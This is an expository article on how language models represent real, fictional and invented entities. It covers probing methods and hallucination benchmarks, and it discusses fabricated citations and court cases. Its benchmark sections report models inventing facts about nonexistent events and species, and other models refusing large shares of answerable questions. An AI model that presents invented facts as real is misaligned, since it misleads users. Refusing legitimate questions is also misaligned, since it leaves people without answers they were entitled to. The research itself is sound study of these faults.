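# Language model representations of real, fictional and unknown entities

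## How a language model could tell real, fictional and unknown names apart

A language model is a computer program whose developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Everything it learns about Napoleon and Sherlock Holmes comes from that text, where both men have a nationality, an address, friends, enemies and a large secondary literature. A historian who doubted that Napoleon existed could examine his letters or his tomb, but a model that learns from text has only other text as evidence.

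Writing about fictional characters differs from writing about real people. Encyclopaedias introduce Holmes as a fictional detective and credit him to Arthur Conan Doyle, while writing about Napoleon connects him to treaties, battles and other people with records of their own. A model could learn this difference, but it is less clear what form the learning would take. Training might produce one general internal mark for things that exist, whatever kind of thing they are. It might instead produce thousands of separate facts, with "fictional" stored for Holmes much as "French" is stored for Napoleon. Or the model might mostly represent how often a name appeared in its training data, with little information about whether the name refers to something real.

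Researchers try to decide between these possibilities by questioning models and examining their internal states. They use "entity" for anything a name supposedly refers to, such as a person, river, company, substance or event, whether or not it exists.

### How a model carries a name, and how researchers read it

Before a model processes a name, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein,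 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The vector that a token carries from layer to layer is called its residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

A model's layers can separate the different meanings of an ambiguous name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) shows that in Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state are mixed together at the start and clearly separated by layer 8. Information flows only forwards through the text, so researchers usually take their readings at the last token of a name, the first point where the model has processed the whole name.

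A model could distinguish entities from one another without representing which of them exist. For example, it could keep Sherlock Holmes and Arthur Conan Doyle perfectly separate but have no information about which of them was a real person.

To find out what a vector contains, researchers often fit a linear probe. They run the model on many names whose properties they already know, record the numbers in the residual stream (the activations), and train a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers and outputs a label. They then test the classifier on new names. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed. A score above 0.5 can have uninteresting causes, such as differences in name length. Brzezinka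 (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous Polish athletes with invented ones in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. For the two smaller models, token count alone distinguished the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.68.

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns directions without being given one. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a latent, or a feature if researchers can attach a meaning to it. Researchers can use directions from either method to steer a model. They replace an activation vector x with x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength, and observe how the model's output changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered models this way in *Do I Know This Entity?*,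 using latents that activate on known or on unknown entities.

Many models have a base version, trained only to predict the next token, and a chat version, trained further to follow instructions and often to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. A base model may therefore carry information about a name without tending to act on it. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents with autoencoders trained on a base model, and could still use those latents to change a chat model's refusals.

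### Four rivers

The Danube runs through Vienna and Budapest and is mentioned in a vast amount of writing. The Wampool is a short river in Cumbria, in the north of England, and few people outside the county mention it. The Anduin is the great river of J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth, and his readers have described its course in detail. The Ondari River does not exist and appears in no story. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) lists it as an invented entity whose real counterpart is the Irrawaddy.

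| River | Class of name | Familiar from text? | Facts to recall? | Exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | famous real | yes | many | yes |
| Wampool | obscure real | barely | few or none | yes |
| Anduin | known fiction | yes | many, all from Tolkien | no |
| Ondari | invented | no | none | no |

The last three columns show three different properties, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from confusing them. Familiarity is how often a name appeared in the model's training data, whatever the name refers to. It comes in degrees. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a familiarity score computed for real entities varies gradually with their popularity rather than jumping between two values.

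Recallable knowledge consists of the facts a model can produce about a name's bearer. Ferrando and colleagues used it to label entities as known if the model got at least two of their attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between. The Anduin, a fictional river, would count as known under this rule if the model were asked about Tolkien's geography.

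Language models can usually recall facts about the names they recognize, but not always. In the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But when Brzezinka had the model describe 42 famous athletes in a sentence each, a strict automatic judge rated none of the descriptions fully correct, compared with 19 for the model with 11 billion parameters. A more lenient judge passed 6 descriptions from the small model and 33 from the larger one. The small model evidently recognized the names but could recall little reliable information about the athletes.

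Whether a river exists is a fact about the river itself, and neither of the other properties settles it. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the residual stream that is strongly active for the Danube and inactive for the Ondari. It may be a familiarity detector, in which case it will also be active for the Anduin, which is fictional but familiar, and nearly inactive for the Wampool, which is real but obscure. Or it may be an existence marker, meaning an internal state that the model uses and that separates what exists from what does not, at equal familiarity. In that case, it will be active for the Wampool and inactive for the Anduin.

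Testing more famous real names against unfamiliar invented ones can't show whether a model has a familiarity detector or an existence marker, because both give the same answers. Comparing the Danube with the Anduin, a famous fictional river, is more useful because only an existence marker separates them. Comparing the Wampool, an obscure real river, with the Anduin is better still, because the two candidates rank them in opposite orders. With real rivers as the positive class, an existence marker would have an AUROC near 1 and a familiarity detector an AUROC near 0.

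Real names can occur far more often in a model's training data than invented ones. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) gives figures for Pythia, a family of models trained only on the Pile, an open collection of text in which anyone can count how often a name occurs. Depending on the type of fact, the median real entity occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented entity between 0 and 2 times. These counts confirm that the invented names were new to the models, but they also mean that a probe that separates the two groups may be detecting little more than frequency.

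When Brzezinka added a class of obscure real entities, familiarity became the natural explanation of the result, because famous and obscure names separated at an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 although all of their bearers exist. But that design has no known fictional entities, such as the Anduin. Sutradhar and Roger do include them, and match each one with a real entity of the same type, such as the Tyrell Corporation of *Blade Runner* with Toyota, or Mordor with Patagonia. However, they have no separate class of obscure real names. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) lacks that class too. Sutradhar and Roger took their existence cloze from this paper, a test that compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as answers to a question about a name. An experiment needs all four rows of the table, and each of these designs covers only three.

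### When there is no verdict

If the model's training text included a few gazetteers and local histories that mention the Wampool, it is fair to expect an existence marker to distinguish the Wampool from the Ondari. If the training text contained nothing about either river, no internal state could classify both correctly except by luck or from the look of the names. The sensible status for both would then be "no verdict", a third option alongside "exists" and "does not exist".

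Herrmann and Levinstein's account of belief allows for the same status. They suggest testing models on claims on which no firm belief would be reasonable, such as the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A representation that strongly marked such a claim as true or false would be badly calibrated.

Fictional names like the Anduin differ from unknown names like the Ondari, though some experiments group the two together. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional cities, medicines and words as neither true nor false, alongside statements that use synthetic names, while granting that many of the fictional entities probably occurred in training text. That is defensible for "The Anduin flows into the Bay of Belfalas", but not for "The Anduin exists", which is plainly false. A model trained on a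 broad range of text has plenty from which to learn that the Anduin is fictional, but nothing about the Ondari.

The form of a name may still offer a hint. A name can look like a Slavic village or like something from a fantasy novel, and a model that has processed millions of names will have picked up such patterns. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to keep this hint small, using a program that invents names from the letter-pair frequencies of real names in the same category. The researchers then check candidate place names against the GeoNames gazetteer and the web. Even so, the paper claims only that the resulting statements are unfamiliar and have no established truth value for the model, not that the names are absent from the training data.

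How strongly a name's absence from a model's training data suggests that the name is invented depends on the kind of thing it names. Sutradhar and Roger's set of invented names includes the element vantalium and the Zathrian Ocean. Chemists publish a complete list of the known elements and any atlas names the oceans, so absence almost proves that such a name is not real. Absence is weaker evidence for the town of Harrowdeen, also in the set, because many real towns and rivers are hardly mentioned in text.

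Suppose people ask about 1,000 river names, of which 900 are real and 100 are invented, and none of the invented names appear in the training text. If one in ten of the real names is also missing from the text, then 190 names are missing, and 90 of those, or just under half, are real. If only one in a hundred of the real names is missing, then 109 names are missing, and 9 of those, or about 8 per cent, are real. The more completely the text covers real rivers, the less likely a missing name is to be real. A model that gives the Ondari River a low probability of being real may therefore be making a sound inference from unfamiliarity, without using an existence marker.

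### Four tests for an existence marker

Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an internal state represents a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for belief-like representations. Such a representation should be mostly right where the model ought to be right (accuracy), stay the same when a sentence is rephrased (coherence), work the same way across subject matters (uniformity), and help determine the output (use).

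Together, these standards suggest four tests for an existence marker. The marker should distinguish real entities from equally familiar fictional ones, and it should do so across kinds of entity. Changing it should change the model's behaviour. It should also be possible for the marker to be wrong about a particular entity.

#### Equal familiarity

A probe can easily show that a model's activations h carry some information about a property Z. Harding measures this information as H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before the activations are known and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's average cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(Z|h), so a successful probe shows that some information is there. But when existence and familiarity are correlated, activations that carry information about one also carry information about the other.

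Researchers studying truth have already had this problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Harding discusses one remedy, which is to experiment on inputs where the correlated properties do not occur together. For rivers, this means comparing real names such as the Danube with fictional ones such as the Anduin, ideally matched for how often they appear in the training text. Researchers can check those counts directly only when the text is open.

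#### Different kinds of entity

Matching names for familiarity does not rule out other explanations. A direction that separates the Danube from the Anduin may respond to elves and dark lords, or more generally to anything that marks a text as a novel. The same direction should therefore also separate Toyota from the Tyrell Corporation, and real minerals from fictional ones. Herrmann and Levinstein define "the same" strictly, so a direction that has to be flipped for a new subject counts as a different way of decoding. They admit that the requirement is partly practical. A model might track truth in one way for cities and another for numbers, and would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They also see weak evidence that this happens, since Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for positive and negated statements about cities.

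Phlogiston is a good hard case that falls outside the four classes. Eighteenth-century chemists believed it was a substance that escapes from burning things. It does not exist, and it is not a fictional creation either. A fiction detector would classify it as real, but an existence marker should not.

#### Effects on behaviour

Harding's test of use is an intervention that reduces the information about one property while leaving the information about other properties nearly unchanged, which the researcher checks with further probes. If the model used the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model that tracks singular and plural should strongly prefer "is" to "are" after "the man with the children". Removing the information about singular and plural should bring the two closer to even odds. If the model moves from "is" to "was" instead, the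 intervention has damaged something else.

The same reasoning applies to steering the Danube towards non-existence. The model should start to describe it as a fictional river, or object to a question about this year's shipping on it, while still placing Vienna on its banks. If the model also stops placing Vienna there, the researcher has probably disturbed familiarity or recall. The choice of task also matters. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that use is harder to check for belief than for grammar, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is doing, and true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. A model writing a fantasy story will describe a boat sailing down the Anduin whether or not its activations represent the river as real.

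#### Being wrong about a particular entity

A model's internal state misrepresents an entity when it generally carries information about whether entities exist but is wrong about that one. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that the River Wampool is fictional. On Harding's account, a researcher should correct the state that supposedly marks the Wampool as fictional, change as little else as possible, and check whether the answer improves. If it does not, the mistake lay elsewhere.

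The most disputed criterion is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. An old view explains representation in terms of information, in the way that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry only true information, so representation needs a looser notion to allow for error. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion redundant, because anything that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out, arguing that it does not by itself explain a system's failures. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general.

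Hoaxes show a good reason to keep the criterion in the case of existence. Suppose a hundred websites soberly describe a town that does not exist, and a model's internal marker classifies the town as existing. The marker is wrong if it represents existence, but correct if it represents "writers treat this as real". These two properties coincide for nearly every name, much as truth coincides with what Herrmann and Levinstein call being true and easily verifiable online. Harding accepts that when properties go together throughout the training data, and nobody can change the information about one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. A model that learns only from text learns about existence almost entirely through what writers treat as real, so an internal state could pass the tests of equal familiarity, different kinds and behaviour without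 settling which of the two properties it represents.

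## What models say when asked about things that do not exist

The simplest way to find out how a model treats a name that refers to nothing is to make one up and ask about it. Researchers can ask directly whether the thing exists ("Is there a river called the Ondari?") or ask a presupposing question, which assumes that it does ("Where does the Ondari rise?"). A person who had never heard of the Ondari would probably answer both with something like "I don't know of any such river". Many language models answer no to the direct question but name a source for the river when asked where it rises.

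### How to make sixty thousand things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) presents 62,411 names for things that do not exist. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, and nearly all the rest are names of events. A program made them by recombining parts of real names. For terms from medicine, science and law, it splices pairs of words while keeping common prefixes and endings whole, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with spliced words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, it takes word sequences that recur across many names, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", and completes them with rarer phrases, producing the Battle for Wagner and a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human.

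Some recombined names will match real things by accident, so Jung and Gonen searched for every candidate in Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopaedias. They searched for each name with four capitalization patterns and removed any name that appeared.

A search with no matches rules out almost everything well documented, but it can easily miss something obscure, such as a village fête. If writers mention a real thing m times on average in a collection of this size, and the mentions are independent, the chance of finding none is e^(−m). That chance is 5 per cent for a thing with three expected mentions and 61 per cent for a thing with half an expected mention. An exact search also misses things that writers recorded under another spelling or word order, and Dolma stops in 2023, so it misses newer things too. Jung and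 Gonen accept that a few of their names may belong to real things. The way they made the names guards against this better than the search does, because randomly joined pieces of language seldom name anything.

A phrase can also make sense without anyone having used it. Doctors would understand "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms in the set, because levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and as specific as rare real ones, but they rated the invented entities as less specific than rare real entities, at 2.64 against 3.62 on a five-point scale.

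### One train crash, two questions

The Delta Air train crash is one of the invented accidents. A model asked "Is the event 'Delta Air train crash' real?" should say no or say that it knows of no such event, and it should answer the same way when asked where the crash happened. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, instead gave the crash a second name, the North Tarrytown train disaster, and placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B said that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in November 2017. Qwen 3 8B, from Alibaba, said there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then described a Delta plane grounded because of a derailment near Atlanta.

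When asked directly, Gemma 3 accepted 54 per cent of the invented accidents as real, and it answered 80 per cent of the location questions as if the accident had happened. The figures were 19 and 32 per cent for Mistral 7B, and 5 and 15 per cent for Qwen 3 8B.

Jung and Gonen used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the answers. An answer counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt, objects to the question, asks for context or answers a corrected version of the question. Every other answer counts as a hallucination, the usual word for invented content that a model presents as fact. On a sample of 120 answers, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers for the six models tested on the whole set, averaged over its 17 categories.

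| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Mean | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

On average, the models accepted the invented item as real in 16.2 per cent of direct questions but explained its meaning as if it existed in 33.4 per cent of cases. Results varied more between models than between questions. Across all four types of question, Gemma 3 hallucinated 73.3 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3 per cent, although the two are similar in size.

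Some of the gap between question types probably arises because a model can answer some questions partly from the name itself. Qwen 3 8B accepted only 2 per cent of invented festivals as real when asked directly, but answered 34 per cent of questions about where they took place. One of those festivals is the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, and "Melbourne" is a reasonable guess if one assumes the festival exists. Questions about meaning can be answered in the same way, since the parts of "levamisole dermatitis" supply a definition. Jung and Gonen also asked about the etymology, uses and nearest relatives of some invented terms. Models hallucinated more on these questions than on those about dates and places, possibly because many different answers would sound acceptable.

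Larger models do not reliably do better. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. On direct questions, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model accepted 8.0 per cent of invented entities, and the 8-billion-parameter version accepted 7.4 per cent. When asked where the entities were, however, the larger model answered 36.2 per cent of the questions and the smaller one 3.7 per cent. A larger model has more material from which to construct an answer. That may explain why results worsened on the location questions, which presuppose that the entity exists, but hardly changed on the direct ones.

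Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, show the widest gap. When set to reason briefly, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 4.7 per cent of invented entities on direct questions but answered 80.4 per cent of the questions about their location. With a medium amount of reasoning, the share of location questions it answered fell to 67.5 per cent. That improvement is hard to interpret because the model ran out of space before finishing about half of those answers, and Jung and Gonen could score only the finished ones.

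### Rejecting invented names and doubting real ones

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on invented names, so Jung and Gonen also tested models on real concepts that occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more often on invented names than on these real concepts. But the three best at rejecting invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than the other models on real concepts, so part of their success may come from a general bias toward abstaining.

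*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on a different set of questions. Its non-existent names come from two tests. MixedEntities swaps words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing species such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and checks the results against the databases that supplied the real names. GeneratedEntities has language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Two models propose names and another combines them, because models often recognize names they invented themselves. A web search then removes any name already in use.

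Models accepted the mixed names far more often. GPT-4o accepted 65.9 per cent of them and 18.7 per cent of the generated ones, while Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60.5 and 13.4 per cent. The paper's discussion mistakenly reverses this comparison, but its table of results is clear. An invented Latin species name may be more convincing than an invented bookshop name. Most species have little written about them, and the form of the name indicates a kingdom and a genus before the model has recalled anything. One Claude model described the invented *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then wrote that this was about all it could confidently provide.

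To test for the opposite error, Bang and colleagues wrote 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia pages that the models had almost certainly been trained on. The next table gives the results as percentages. The first column of figures averages the two tests with invented names, and the other two columns come from the Wikipedia questions.

| Model | Accepts invented names | Declines answerable questions | Answers them correctly |
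|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9 | 56.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 83.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0 | 52.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8 | 20.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 4.1 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4 | 7.8 | 17.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B declined 87 per cent of questions about invented names, but it also declined 83 per cent of answerable questions, so it barely distinguished the two. GPT-4o accepted three times as many invented names as Llama 3.1 8B, but its refusals were a much better indication that a name was invented, because it declined 58 per cent of questions about invented names and only 4 per cent of answerable ones. The comparison is rough, because a model may recognise the person in a Wikipedia question but decline to answer because it cannot recall the date. Still, Llama 3.3 declined far fewer questions of both kinds than Llama 3.1 of the same size, which suggests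 that developers can change how readily a model answers without improving its ability to tell which names are real.

The same pattern appears when the questions cover only real entities. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B described the same share of entities correctly, 38.8 per cent. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 per cent and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained more often on entities it did not know. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

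### Why some questions get an answer for any name

How often models invent an answer depends on both the wording of the question and the kind of fact it asks for. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in, the constellation a star belongs to or a person's father. They made up 200 subjects for each relation and asked four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions that assumed these subjects existed. One model answered that Tedoso Hall, an invented landmark, is in the United States.

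Their explanation concerns how simply a model's internal vectors for subjects relate to its vectors for answers. To measure this they used real facts. For each pair, such as a real landmark and its country, they took the subject's vector s from a middle layer and the answer's vector o from a layer near the end. They then fitted one formula per relation to three quarters of the pairs:

ô = W s + b

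Here ô is the predicted answer vector, W is a matrix and b a fixed vector, and both are the same for every landmark. On the remaining quarter of the pairs, they measured how much closer the formula comes to the direction of the right answer than the unchanged subject vector does:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A relation with a high Δcos is close to linear, so one formula works for nearly all its subjects. Example scores were 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

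Such a formula always returns something. The subject vector s is the average subject vector plus whatever is particular to this subject. The fitting method guarantees that the average subject vector maps exactly to the average answer vector, and only the particular part moves the result away from there. An invented landmark has little that is particular to it beyond the look of its name, so the result stays near the average of all the countries, close to a common answer such as the United States. If the model does something similar when it answers, it will have a plausible country available for any landmark. For a relation that fits the formula badly, the model would have to rely on what it has learned about the particular subject, and it has learned nothing about an invented one.

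The models' behaviour fits this account. All four invented answers more often for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. In two larger Mistral models, the correlation was 0.90 with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 with 123 billion. Lu and colleagues also examined wrong answers about real subjects. For more linear relations, the models gave wrong answers of the right type, such as a real company as the maker of a product, while for less linear ones they often named people who do not exist.

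A simpler explanation is that some questions have few possible answers, so a blind guess sounds more plausible. There are seven continents, for example, but an enormous number of possible fathers. Lu and colleagues tested this with six measures of how varied the real answers to each relation are. Linearity still helped to predict invented answers after they controlled for any one of these measures, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when that measure was the effective number of different answers. With only 15 relations per model, the two explanations are hard to separate. Lu and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet altered the supposed formula inside a model to see whether the invented answers stop.

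### What the 2026 models do

Most of the models covered so far are small or old. The newest in PhantomBench date from 2025, and the newest in HalluLens is GPT-4o. Evaluations of the leading models of 2026 mostly test something similar, but don't separately measure how the models respond to invented names.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report of test results, has a section on false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, gives honesty scores on this test of 80.0 per cent for Mythos Preview and 76.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A press article, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92 honesty rate fewer hallucinations* (2026), reports that Opus 4.7 pushed back on 77.2 per cent of false premises. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the caption of the Mythos plot reads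 "Dishonesty rate", which would reverse the result, though the plot's title and context suggest the caption is a mistake. If 80 per cent is the honesty rate, these models still accepted between a fifth and a quarter of false premises. A false premise can also be an error about something real, such as a person's birthplace, and the scores do not show how many of the premises were that something exists.

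Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on false premises, but it reports results on factual questions answered without access to sources. On these, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. The trade-off seen in the Llama models therefore still exists in frontier models.

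Models from other laboratories show it too. *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate how to use*, a web article that credits the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge. The article gives its hallucination rate as 86 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The two GPT-5.5 figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both be shares of all the questions. If the 86 per cent is a share of the 43 per cent of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, it answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly and declined only 6 per cent.

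Two tests with images come closer to a presupposing question, although they use no invented names. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six leading models 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. In the easiest category, where the instruction referred to an object missing from the scene, the models abstained only 41.3 per cent of the time. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, model size made little difference, and more reasoning led to fewer abstentions. The paper suggests that extra reasoning may help a model construct a plausible plan or workaround, which would also explain the high rates of the reasoning models in PhantomBench.

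*EarthRecord* (2026) found the opposite fault in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, which declined 38.8 per cent of the recognition questions in a test with decades of satellite images, although every one of those questions had an answer. It declined 25 of them on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

Many people now use models that search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps with their invented names, since the search returns nothing and the model treats that as a sign that the name isn't real. But the answer then depends on the absence of search results, so it is weak evidence of what the model represents internally.

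### A missing verdict or an unused one

A model might reject a name in one question and accept it in another for either of two reasons. It may not represent whether the thing exists, and may just give the usual reply to each kind of question. People tend to ask whether something is real when they doubt it, and where a festival takes place when the festival exists. A model with no information about a name could learn from such text to answer "no" to the direct question and "Melbourne" to the one that assumes the festival exists. Alternatively, the model may represent whether the thing exists but use that information only when asked about it directly.

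PhantomBench's percentages show that the inconsistency concerns the same names. GPT-OSS, reasoning briefly, accepted 4.7 per cent of the invented entities but answered the location question for 80.4 per cent of them. It therefore rejected at least 75.7 per cent of the entities in reply to one question and gave them a location in reply to the other. However, both explanations predict this.

Changing the instructions gives better evidence that models can judge a subject to be unknown and still invent an answer about it. In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which encourages guessing. When they told the models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know", most of the models invented no answers or almost none. The subjects and questions were the same, so most of these models could evidently avoid inventing an answer.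 The evidence would be stronger with a check that the same instruction left their answers about real subjects intact. Without that check, the models may just have been declining every question.

Training to be an assistant can have a similar effect. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B declined 33.5 per cent of the questions about invented subjects, and the chat version declined 79.5 per cent. Researchers at Anthropic have described a circuit in one of their chat models that makes the model decline by default unless it recognizes a name. The Bielik models almost never refused to describe invented athletes, even though their activations separated them well from famous ones, so a model's activations can evidently contain information that its answers do not reflect.

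The results for Llama 3.1 8B are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model detects that a term is invented but fails to use that information in its answers. It accepted 14.3 per cent of a sample of invented terms as real when asked directly, but gave a date for only 0.9 per cent. If it refused to give dates because it had detected that the terms were invented, it should not have affirmed their existence so much more often. A general tendency to avoid giving dates explains the difference better. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not support the idea either, since it accepted 29.3 per cent of invented entities when asked directly and explained the meaning of nearly the same share, 28.6 per cent.

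Even where models do leave some information unused, it may have little to do with existence.

Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with abstention on rare real names, but only 0.32 with abstention on common real names. One would expect this difference if the models were responding to unfamiliarity.

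PhantomBench counts both "I know of no such festival" and "there is no such festival" as abstentions, though only the second claims that the festival doesn't exist. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test for models that can look things up in a set of documents, scores the two separately. Some of its questions are about items that appeared only after the documents' cut-off date, and it treats a flat denial that such an item exists as an unsupported claim. The paper notes that inferring non-existence from the lack of any mention is only a heuristic.

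Two of the relations in Lu and colleagues' test concern superheroes, and they also show that unfamiliarity is different from non-existence. A model that gives the secret identity of a superhero made up for the test has hallucinated. Saying that Batman is Bruce Wayne is correct, even though Batman does not exist either, because people have written about Batman and not about the made-up superhero.

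To find out whether models use a judgment about whether a thing exists when they answer, researchers would have to ask both kinds of question about all four classes of name. The Anduin would be especially informative, because a model might answer that the river flows into the Bay of Belfalas and then, when asked directly, that it is fictional. Those two answers would show that the model separates what it can recall about a thing from whether the thing exists. Answers about invented names can't show this, because the model has nothing to recall about them.

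## Names that models make up in their own answers

Researchers supply the invented names in benchmarks, but models also make up names in their own answers. A model may cite a nonexistent paper when it lists sources, or use a nonexistent software package when it writes code. If a model has an existence marker, it should separate the names the model learned in training from the ones it makes up. A difference in familiarity could also separate them, so whether a separation is evidence of an existence marker depends on the details of the experiment.

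### Papers, court cases and software packages

In one of the first careful measurements of invented references, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that they found 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's to be entirely fabricated. Xu and colleagues tested 13 newer models in a 2026 benchmark and found fabrication rates between 14 and 95 per cent, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026).

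Far fewer invented references reach finished papers, because people supply most references themselves and check some of the rest. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Real titles can also fail to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers subtracted the failure rate from before language models were widely used. In August 2025 the remaining failures made up 0.27 per cent of references in a sample of journal articles and 1.91 per cent in SSRN, an archive of social science preprints. Assuming the trend continued to December, the researchers estimate that four archives gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

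Papers that models invent often list real people as authors. These listed authors were 22.2 per cent less likely than authors in ordinary references to match a researcher's profile, but those who did match had published 68.8 per cent more than authors listed on comparable real papers. A single reference may therefore combine the name of a prominent scientist with the title of a paper that does not exist.

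Courts have the same problem, but it is less well measured there. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, includes *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, in which a lawyer relied on ten cases that ChatGPT had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the database's total as 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, according to the vendor Vaquill's blog. These totals depend partly on how many lawyers use models and how many fabrications judges notice, so they are not error rates. The database also includes false quotations from real cases, as Pfefferkorn points out.

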